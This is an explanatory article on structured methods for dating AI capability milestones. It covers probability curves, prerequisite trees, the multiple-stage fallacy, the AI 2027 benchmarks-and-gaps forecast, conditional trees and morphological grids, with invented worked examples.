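# Structured methods for forecasting when AI will reach capability milestones

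## What a dated forecast of an AI milestone contains

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do and when, using a method that other people can inspect. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) applies the term to any prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of a useful machine or process. In artificial intelligence, forecasting centres on milestones, which are specified capabilities whose first appearance someone can date, such as beating the world chess champion. Governments, AI companies and research funders want these forecasts because many of their possible responses, from writing safety rules to building power stations, take years.

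A dated forecast has four parts, whatever method produced it: the milestone, a written test for whether and when it has been reached, a probability for each date, and the conditions the forecaster assumes. Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a survey for NATO's aerospace advisory group, cites a similar scheme from 1975 with a qualitative element, a quantitative element, a time and a probability.

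### The milestone and its test

Suppose the milestone is that AI can keep a company's books. Two accountants could look at the same software and disagree about whether this has already happened, because one requires only that it sort invoices and the other requires that it close the year without help. A resolution criterion is a written test that prevents this disagreement by fixing in advance what will count. For this milestone, the criterion might be that an independent auditor publishes a report finding that a single AI system kept the complete accounts of ten firms for a full financial year, that nobody corrected an entry, and that all ten sets of accounts passed. The date of the milestone would be the date of the report.

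Because the trial takes a year and the audit some months more, a criterion this precise dates the milestone well after the software could first do the work. If no auditor ever runs the trial, the question stays open however good the software becomes.

Nobody can check a forecast of a vague target. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues argue that a target usually has to be well specified and unambiguously evaluable to be useful, and their main example is chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Because they used a rating scale, others could check their forecast. Most other early forecasts were about something like "machine intelligence", which has no rating scale,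 and they did badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say only that vagueness and failure may be linked, and one success at chess hardly proves it.

### From a curve to a median and an interval

Forecasters can give a cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by a given date, though few can honestly name a single date. This probability can only stay level or rise as the date moves later. Here is an invented forecast for the bookkeeping milestone, as someone might make it at the end of 2026.

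| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has arrived | Chance that it arrives between the row above and this one |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 28% | 18% |
| 2030 | 50% | 22% |
| 2032 | 68% | 18% |
| 2035 | 80% | 12% |
| 2040 | 90% | 10% |
| 2050 | 95% | 5% |
| Later, or never | | 5% |

The median is the date at which the curve passes 50%, here the end of 2030. An 80% interval runs from the date at which the curve reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%, here from the end of 2028 to the end of 2040. This interval extends two years before the median and ten years after it. Forecasts of this kind are often lopsided in this way because a milestone that hasn't been reached yet can't arrive before today but could be delayed indefinitely.

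"50% by 2030" covers everything up to the end of that year. The cumulative probability rises from 28% to 50% during 2030, so the chance that the milestone arrives *in* 2030 is 22%. A newspaper that reports the forecast as "experts expect it in 2030" is therefore misleading, because the forecaster would give odds of about seven to two against arrival in that year. Even "by 2030" is ambiguous, since the probability is 28% if it means by the start of the year.

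A forecast is hard to interpret without the date it was made, because its probabilities change as time passes without a success. Suppose that 2029 ends, no auditor has reported a success, and the forecaster has learnt nothing else. The forecaster must then remove the 28% assigned to dates up to the end of 2029 and scale the remaining 72% up to 100%. The new median is where the old curve passes 64% (28 plus half of 72), around the middle of 2032 if the probability is spread evenly within each row. That is a year and a half later than the old median, though the forecaster's beliefs about how hard bookkeeping is have not changed.

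The bottom row also matters because some forecasters quote a median that assumes the milestone will eventually arrive. With 5% on "never", this assumption makes almost no difference. With 40% on "never", the conditional median is the date by which the full curve reaches 30%, and a reader who mistakes it for an ordinary median will think the forecaster is far more confident of arrival by that date than they are.

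Real curves have the same shape. Metaculus, a website that pools probability forecasts from its users, hosts the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). In August 2025, the pooled forecast of 1,741 users gave a 25% chance of this happening by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with 1.4% on dates after 2199. The range Metaculus reports, from November 2027 to December 2041, covers the middle 50% of the probability, so it is narrower than an 80% interval from the same forecast would be.

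A forecaster can draw such a curve by starting with either dates or probabilities. Dalkey writes in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (1967) that in a typical exercise, experts estimate either the dates when technological possibilities will come true or the probability that each will come true by given dates.

### The conditions

Hetman says projections hold so long as the structure that produced the past continues, an assumption he calls a serious limitation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say they largely assume that investment and technical improvement will persist. They also list what might break this assumption, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation.

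A single overall probability can hide the conditions it depends on. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that investment continues, and gives the bookkeeping milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2030 if it does and a 20% chance if it slumps. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, which matches the 50% in the table but isn't the forecaster's estimate under either condition. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts for a related reason. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

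### Existence, deployment and effect on society

People who seem to disagree about a date may have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events. A capability *exists* when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. *Deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. The *onset of societal transformation* comes later, when large-scale, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics appear. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

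Forecasters drew finer distinctions half a century ago. Hetman reproduces a list of seven levels that a forecast may refer to: scientific understanding, demonstration in a laboratory, a full-scale prototype, first operational use, wide adoption, social and economic consequences, and the future conditions that will call for some new capability. He says confusion arises because people mix these levels thoughtlessly.

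The length of the gaps between an AI capability, its deployment and its effect on productivity is an empirical question, and the available precedents measure different gaps. Sarma and colleagues report that sector-wide productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which shows that software can spread fast but not how soon productivity gains follow. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment. The gaps could also lengthen if a company keeps its best system to itself for reasons of secrecy, law or strategy.

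### How the definition moves the date

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. Two Metaculus questions show the effect of changing the definition. In January 2020, the user Anthony (2020) posted a question on "weakly general" AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2023 copy) requires a single software system to meet a list of criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. The first is passing a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition for conversation programs. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation.

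The question on the "first general AI system" has a harder list of tasks. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a prediction market that mirrors the question, gives the list. Each task need only be one that *some* humans could complete. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and is adversarial, with judges instructed to probe.

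Metaculus's list of AGI questions, in a copy dated 26 July 2026, gave a forecast of 23 August 2028 for the weaker definition of AGI and October 2032 for the stronger, a gap of four years. Both forecasts are for the date a system is publicly announced, so a laboratory could meet either definition in private some time earlier.

Surveys can produce far wider gaps. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median dates of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for full automation of labour. The same label can also mean different things. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another, following an older survey, as systems that do most professions as well as a typical human.

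They also argue that forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys because a platform must narrow "AGI" to something checkable, and narrow targets are easier to meet. This is plausible for the Metaculus pair, but a narrow definition doesn't always give an earlier date. The bookkeeping criterion, for example, pushes the date later because it requires a trial and an audit. Perfect definitions wouldn't end the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

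### Forecasting forward and planning backward

Exploratory forecasting means reasoning forward from present trends to what will be possible. Normative forecasting means reasoning backward from a goal to what somebody must achieve first. Hetman traces the distinction to Erich Jantsch's 1967 review for the OECD. By 1969 it was familiar enough for Roberts, at MIT, to appraise it critically in *Exploratory and normative technological forecasting*.

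An exploratory forecaster of the bookkeeping milestone would chart how many entries the best software gets right each year and extend the line. A normative forecaster might start from a tax authority's goal of automatic accounts for every small firm by 2035, and conclude that liability rules must be in place by 2033 and a successful trial finished by 2031. The 2033 and 2031 dates are deadlines rather than predictions, and have no probabilities attached.

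In practice the two kinds overlap. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip followed a regular curve. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the curve predicted so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into a formal roadmap. IEEE's *Technology forecasting* describes a roadmap as a plan that identifies the research, manufacturing capabilities and standards a product needs by a target date, and coordinates the firms whose investments have to fit together. Once firms invest to keep to the curve, their investment partly causes its later accuracy.

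This mixture goes back to the field's first customers, who were planners. According to the National Research Council, modern technology forecasting arguably began in 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces. The report surveyed the technology that had come out of the war and suggested research to pursue. RAND took up the work for the Air Force in the late 1940s. In a 1964 RAND study, the organisers asked experts for breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, which combined a normative question with an exploratory one. The journal article *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1966) opened by observing that government and industrial leaders were using the term "technological forecasting" more and more, with little agreement on what it meant. The speakers at the October 1967 military symposium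 where Dalkey spoke included people from RAND, Lockheed, the electronics and car-parts firm TRW and the US Navy. Private firms adopted the methods widely over the 1960s and 1970s.

The National Research Council counts a forecast as successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, even if the forecast is inaccurate. That standard is reasonable for a firm that revises its plans every year. It is less helpful when a costly decision depends on whether a milestone arrives in 2028 or 2040. The Council also concedes that only hindsight can show whether a decision was good.

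### Five families of method

Scholars classify forecasting methods in many ways. The National Research Council lists four types; Calleja-Sanz, Olivella-Nadal and Solé-Parellada (2020), in *Technology Forecasting*, use five blocks; Porter (2010), in *Technology foresight*, lists thirteen families; and Ciarli, Coad and Rafols (2015) review 22 techniques, counting only quantitative ones. For dating AI milestones, the most useful distinction is whether a method produces a date on its own.

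| Family | Input | Output | A date by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective trees | A goal, split level by level into sub-goals and prerequisites | What must come first, sometimes with weights for importance | No; someone must add a time for each prerequisite |
| Morphological analysis | The dimensions of a problem and the possible states of each | The combinations of states that are consistent | No |
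| Expert panels, surveys and platforms | A question with a resolution criterion, and people's judgements | Dates, or probabilities by date | Yes |
| Trend extrapolation | Past measurements, a fitted curve and a threshold | The date at which the curve crosses the threshold | Yes, once someone has chosen the threshold |
| Models of computing power and research effort | Growth rates for hardware, spending, efficiency and research work, plus an estimate of what the milestone requires | A date or a probability curve | Yes, given that estimate |

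## Objective trees: dating a milestone through its prerequisites

An objective tree splits a goal into its prerequisites, and splits each of those again until the lowest-level tasks are small enough for someone to assign or estimate. Objective trees are a tool of normative forecasting, and planners in the 1960s used them to decide what research to fund. To get a date from one, a forecaster has to supply time estimates and a rule for combining them.

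### Building and weighting the tree

The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Methodology Catalog* (1983) gives analysts rules for drawing a tree. A node is any point where the tree divides. The branches under a node must cover every possibility without overlapping, and each branch must belong to only one node on the level above. One example starts from American national objectives and descends through a kind of war, close combat and an infantry assault to the soldier's basic weapon and finally that weapon's propulsion.

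For software that keeps a company's books, the first level of the tree might have three branches: reading invoices and bank records, settling ambiguous items, and leaving a record that an auditor can follow. Settling ambiguous items might split into remembering how the firm treated similar items earlier in the year and asking staff for missing facts. DIA calls this a problem tree because every branch under a node must succeed for the node to succeed. In a solution tree, the branches are alternatives, and only one has to succeed.

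Honeywell, an American maker of control equipment, pioneered assigning numbers to the branches. It named its system PATTERN, for Planning Assistance Through Technical Evaluation of Relevance Numbers. Sigford and Parvin (1965) describe how experts from several of the company's divisions first wrote a two-volume "scenario" to give the judges a common description to work from. A relevance tree then recorded the judges' collective judgement on thousands of decisions. Honeywell first used PATTERN to set long-range research priorities in aeronautics and space, and later extended it to all the military and space work that interested the company.

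Szakasits explained the scoring in *Selection of Mission Oriented Technical Programmes*, a lecture he gave in Budapest in 1970. Judges rate each element only by what it contributes to the level directly above. They use several criteria with different weights, and the criteria change from level to level. Importance counts most near the top, while economic matters, such as whether the means are available and how long they would take to secure, count more near the bottom. The judges also check how many elements on the level above need a given item.

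A simple method is to weight each criterion, divide one point among the branches on each criterion, and take each branch's weighted average. Here are invented numbers for the bookkeeping tree.

| Prerequisite | Share for preventing errors (weight 0.5) | Share for saving staff time (weight 0.5) | Relevance number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and bank records | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Settling ambiguous items | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
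| Leaving a record an auditor can follow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The relevance numbers under a node sum to 1. To compare items lower in the tree, the judges multiply the numbers along the path from the top. Suppose "settling ambiguous items" has an overall relevance of 0.5, and under it, remembering past treatment gets 0.6 and asking staff gets 0.4. Their overall relevance numbers are then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A research manager could read these as shares of a budget.

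The ranking depends partly on how the analyst drew the tree. The auditor's record ties for first place at 0.30. If the analyst splits it into three equal parts, each part scores 0.10 and falls to the bottom of the list, even though the software needs the record as much as before.

Relevance numbers don't give dates. If nobody could produce the auditor's record before 2040, the milestone could not arrive before then either, even if the record's relevance number were only 0.01, because the tree requires every branch. The time needed to secure the means did affect scores in PATTERN, but it was only one criterion among several, so the weighted average obscures it. DIA states that analysts do not use relevance trees to predict events. It allows the weights to represent the probability of accomplishing each item within a given time, but this is hard to reconcile with its rule that the weights under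 a node sum to 1. Under that rule, three prerequisites that are each 90% likely would each get a weight of a third.

### From prerequisites to a date

A milestone that needs all of its prerequisites arrives when the last one does, so prerequisites due in 2028, 2030 and 2035 put it in 2035. If any one of them would be enough, the milestone arrives with the first, in 2028. When steps can only happen one after another, their durations add up, so steps of two, three and five years that begin at the start of 2027 finish at the start of 2037.

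Forecasters usually have probabilities instead of fixed dates. For example, three prerequisites might have chances F₁(t), F₂(t) and F₃(t) of being in place by date t. If the three are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the forecaster's probabilities for the others, the chance that all are in place by then is F₁(t) × F₂(t) × F₃(t). The chance that at least one is in place is 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)) × (1 − F₃(t)).

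Suppose a milestone has three prerequisites, each 50% likely to be met by 2030. If they are independent, the milestone's probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, when it needs all three, and 1 − 0.125, or 87.5%, when any one suffices. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all are met or none are, the probability is 50% in both cases.

Prerequisites are usually partly correlated because they share causes. Suppose investment in AI has a 50% chance of continuing, and each prerequisite is 80% likely to be met by 2030 if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't. Each prerequisite still has a 50% chance, but the chance of meeting all of them, or at least one, is closer to 50% than it would be if they were independent.

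| Chance of the milestone by 2030 | Independent | Linked through investment | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three required | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| Any one suffices | 87.5% | 74% | 50% |

Forecasters can easily miss such links in a tree because each branch attaches to only one node. If cheaper training and cheaper use of AI both depend on the supply of chips, one shortage delays both. A forecaster who enters chips in two places and treats them as independent counts the same risk twice. The PATTERN check on how many elements need each item would at least reveal the overlap.

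The choice of rule can move a median by years. Suppose each of three independent prerequisites has the same curve as the invented bookkeeping forecast in the previous section, which passes 50% at the end of 2030 and 80% at the end of 2035. If the milestone needs all three, its median falls late in 2035, when each curve reaches 79.4%, since 0.794 cubed is one half. If any one is enough, the median falls in the middle of 2029, when each curve reaches 20.6%.

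The median time to complete steps in series is generally not the sum of the steps' medians. Suppose two independent steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each step's median is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median for the pair is eleven years. If the steps are perfectly correlated, the median for the pair is two years. The same estimates for the individual steps can therefore support very different dates, depending on what the forecaster assumes about the correlation between them.

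### Ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043

Forecasters have almost never used formal objective trees to date AI milestones, and no published AI date appears to come from a weighted relevance tree like Honeywell's. They have instead adopted the arithmetic of prerequisites, mostly applying it to a single unbranched chain.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) built a chain of required conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems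 already deployed at scale by 2043, and called it "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from a system that is highly capable but expensive.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
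| Industry invents cheap, capable robots and produces them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

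The 16% for running costs lowers the total more than any other factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that amount. They put present hardware at about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve by no more than about 100 times in fifteen years. They reached 16% by combining these two uncertain quantities. The 46% for chips and power also depends on how much computation AGI needs. Manufacturing is easy if it needs about 100,000 silicon wafers, but the investment is close to impossible if it needs a billion.

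Without the five possible derailments, the result would still be only 1.1%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders differ from the contest's judges mostly on the technical and industrial steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying a long list of probabilities like this one is valid, although many readers distrust it. The chance that A, B and C all happen equals the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both, so any error has to be in the list of steps or in the numbers attached to them.

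Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people make such errors in a predictable direction. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, making the overall chance 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

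Yudkowsky's first explanation is that people fail to condition properly, a claim Jeff Kaufman quotes and questions in his blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). Silver had to imagine a world in which Trump had already won several rounds and ask what else would be true of that world. According to Yudkowsky, Silver probably pictured the same weak candidate he had started with somehow reaching the later rounds. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by assuming that AGI exists and then estimating progress in robotics as if there were no AGI to help.

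Another cause is reluctance to state high probabilities. Someone who has read that people are overconfident may hesitate to write 95% even when it is justified. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a forecaster who avoids such apparently overconfident numbers can drive the probability of anything towards zero by listing more stages. Ten stages at 90% multiply to 35%, and ten at 80% to 11%, so slightly too much caution at each stage cuts the answer to less than a third. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result, which treats a solution tree as a problem tree.

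Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they say they didn't leave out alternative routes, because they kept the steps generic and didn't assume any particular algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips from expensive factories. They also say their probabilities are conditional. Their figures for cheap chips and for new factories and power plants are well above what they would give without assuming AGI, and their figures for avoiding war and regulation are lower, because they expect AGI to provoke both.

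The reply answers the objection about missing routes reasonably well, since it is hard to see how AI could do most human work without meeting the first five conditions in some form. It is less convincing on conditioning, because a single probability for each step doesn't account for timing. The 60% for robots looks low if affordable AGI arrives in 2030 and has thirteen years to help design them, but generous if it arrives in 2042 and has only one. Similarly, a war in 2040 matters only if the earlier steps are still unfinished by then. A forecaster could account for this by giving each step a spread of dates.

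The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the estimated chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%, raises the answer from 0.4% to 12%. Those changes would need evidence, especially on running costs, but "less than 1%" is still a much firmer conclusion than ten rough judgements can support.

A forecaster who lists alternative routes to a milestone can instead overestimate its probability, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the chance may be close to 10%.

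### Benchmarks and gaps

A chain of steps produces a date directly. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used one for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Their milestone was the "superhuman coder". An AI company has reached it when 5% of its computing budget would be enough to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. They used two methods, one that extends the trend in time horizons (the length of task that AI can complete) and one they called "benchmarks and gaps".

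It starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as speeding up code that trains AI models. On the five tasks Lifland and Jurkovic used, the median human scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI system scored about 0.6 when allowed to keep the best of several attempts. They counted a score of 1.5 as saturation, which they took to be roughly the level of the best humans. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past high scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. Each also gave an 80% interval for saturation based on their own judgement. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

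They then listed what a system that had saturated RE-Bench still couldn't do, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close. Each stage adds a difficulty to the previous one, so an AI system must pass them in order. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates. These are the medians, in months at the 2024 rate of AI progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
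|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed and thirty times the number of agents | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
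| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums in the last row are only a rough guide, because the estimates have long upper tails and their medians don't add up to the median of the total. For working without ready-made tests, Lifland's median is six months and his 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months. He and Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution for this gap, which is skewed and allows only positive values, so those figures imply an average of about 21 months. They therefore ran a simulation that drew a duration for every gap, made long durations tend to occur together, and added them up. The simulation then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up AI research, and adjusted for delays in adoption and for companies having better systems in private than in public.

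The method gave Lifland a median of 2028, Jurkovic 2027 and FutureSearch 2032. The 80% intervals all began in 2025 or 2026; Jurkovic's ended in 2044 and the other two ran past 2050. In May 2025 Lifland revised his inputs after criticism, and his median moved to 2030, with an interval from 2026 to 2095. In December he and Jurkovic reported a programming error in how the model accounted for AI speeding up research. In their example, AI should have multiplied the pace of progress by 1.87 halfway along the path, but the code would have multiplied it by 3.06. The error shifted the median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published a new model at the end of that month.

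Because each gap has its own estimate, readers can see where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch's medians add up to 42 months more than Jurkovic's. Two gaps, working without ready-made tests and "anything not listed", account for 27 of those months. On month-long tasks, where the data were better, FutureSearch was more optimistic than Jurkovic. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated most of the other gaps much less rigorously, so the largest disagreements were about gaps with weaker evidence. FutureSearch still endorsed the approach. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027: not so fast*, it gave a median of January 2032 within the model and November 2033 after allowing for other influences.

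A forecaster who adds up gaps can also leave one out. DIA warned in 1983 that planners would never consider a branch missing from the tree, and that it might matter more than those they had drawn. *Comments on AI 2027* similarly objects to this method because people are poor at judging which capabilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A respondent there agrees that this has happened, noting that people once thought chess would take general intelligence, but argues that earlier tests were more obviously far from superhuman coding than RE-Bench is. The "anything not listed" row is meant to cover omissions, with estimates ranging from 3 to 14.7 months, but this gives little protection if whole categories of work are missing. A forecaster can also count too much, for instance by estimating how long a gap would take to close on its own when engineers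 will have closed part of it while working on the previous one.

The two AI forecasts differ in their conditions as well as their milestones. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their models that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption would occur. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included similar events among their ten factors, and also required robots and mass deployment, which a superhuman coder does not need. So someone could consistently expect superhuman coding by 2030 and doubt that AI will do nearly all human work by 2043.

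### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts which events would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, instead of drawing up the list of steps themselves. The same procedure would work for any yes-or-no question, including whether AI will reach a milestone by a given year.

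A node in a conditional tree is an event that makes the final outcome more or less likely, even if it is neither a requirement for that outcome nor a cause of it. Forecasters therefore don't have to list everything that must happen first, but they can no longer get a date by taking the latest date among the branches. Instead, the tree gives the probability of the outcome if the event happens and the probability if it doesn't.

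The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good forecasting records. In each interview, which took about an hour, the interviewee gave a probability for the final outcome, named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability, and estimated the size of each change. A separate team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used their answers, along with rankings from a few colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to choose which questions to examine further.

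To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured each one's "value of information", which is how far its answer should be expected to move a forecaster's belief about the final outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2035. If an event with a 20% chance of happening occurred, the forecast would rise to 80%, and if it didn't happen, the forecast would fall to 42.5%. On the simplest measure, the expected movement is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 12 percentage points. An event that would make the milestone certain but has only a 1% chance of happening gives an expected movement of about one point. The study mainly used a similar measure, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should be expected to remove.

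The eight superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Answering the top one, about AI causing large-scale deaths and meeting an ineffectual response, would remove 6.34% of the uncertainty on average, against 0.28% for the best platform question. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

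The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interview questions. The researchers had chosen most of them for their high scores in the first round, which came partly from the same eight superforecasters who made the final ratings. They had chosen the platform questions for popularity. All eight superforecasters also put the chance of extinction from AI at under 1%, and the events that would change their forecasts may not be the ones that would change a worried expert's. Even for the best question, 6% of the uncertainty is not very much.

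A smaller exercise in the same study may be more useful for dating milestones. The researchers took four high-scoring questions and asked the superforecasters to judge how likely each of the sixteen combinations of yes and no answers was. This directly captures how the events depend on one another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead used a single conditional probability at each step, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation. The number of judgements doubles with each added question, so ten questions would need 1,024.

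The scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they may predict this badly. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

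## Morphological analysis: mapping the combinations of conditions

Morphological analysis means listing the possible states of each dimension of a problem and studying which combinations are consistent. Superforecasters gave McCaslin and colleagues a probability for each of sixteen combinations of yes and no answers. These combinations form a small morphological grid, although morphological analysis normally leaves out probabilities. A forecaster can use an objective tree to find out what a milestone requires, and a morphological grid to lay out the combinations of conditions under which it might arrive.

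The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered morphological analysis. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes it as a way to investigate every relationship in a problem that has many dimensions and is hard to measure. Ritchey, of the Swedish Morphological Society, has used computer-aided versions for Swedish public agencies, including the rescue services.

### Checking pairs instead of whole combinations

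Here is an invented grid for the state of AI at the end of 2030.

| Dimension | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress, compared with 2026 | Slower | Unchanged | Faster |
| Main source of progress | More computing power | Better algorithms from human researchers | AI systems doing most of the research |
| Concentration of developers | One is a year ahead of the rest | A few are level | Many are level |
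| Access to the best system | Its developer keeps it private | Customers can rent it | Anyone can download it |
| Regulation | Almost none | National licences | An international cap on computing power for training |

A combination takes one state from each of the five rows, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. Few panels have the patience to discuss them all. They can judge pairs of states instead, because two incompatible states rule out every combination that contains both. This step is called cross-consistency assessment. Five rows make ten pairs of rows, each with nine pairs of states, so the panel has 90 judgements to make.

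The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of states in all the rows. To count the pairs, an analyst multiplies the numbers of states for every two rows and adds up the results. As rows are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) calculates that nine rows with four states each give 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs.

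Suppose the panel decides that progress can't be slower than in 2026 if AI systems are doing most of the research. This forbidden pair fixes two rows, and the other three can be filled in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, so the judgement removes 27 combinations and leaves 216. Next the panel decides that no developer can stay a year ahead if anyone can download the best system, since rivals would copy it. This also rules out 27 combinations, but three of them contain the first forbidden pair and were already removed, so 192 remain. A third judgement, that computing power can't be the main source of progress under a cap on computing power, leaves 168.

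Three judgements out of 90 have removed 31% of the grid. Real panels remove far more, typically 90% or even 99%, according to Ritchey's later overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (2022).

Readers can use the remaining grid to make deductions that no single judgement contains. If a reader selects slower progress and an international cap, the only source of progress left is better algorithms from human researchers. Ritchey uses software that lets a user fix some of the states and then displays which others are still possible.

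A panel can rule out a pair for three kinds of reason. Some pairs are contradictory by definition. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, Ritchey found that the policy "all get same shelter quality" contradicted building shelters only in the largest cities. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as reducing earthquake damage by preventing earthquakes. The third kind of reason is normative, meaning that the panel thinks the pair is unwise or wrong. Ritchey accepts normative exclusions if the panel labels them clearly, but they are a mistake in a forecast because undesirable futures can still happen.

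The judgement about slower progress and AI-run research is of the second kind, and it is debatable because AI systems might do most of the research while a chip shortage slowed progress. If that is possible, the panel wrongly ruled out 27 futures with this one judgement.

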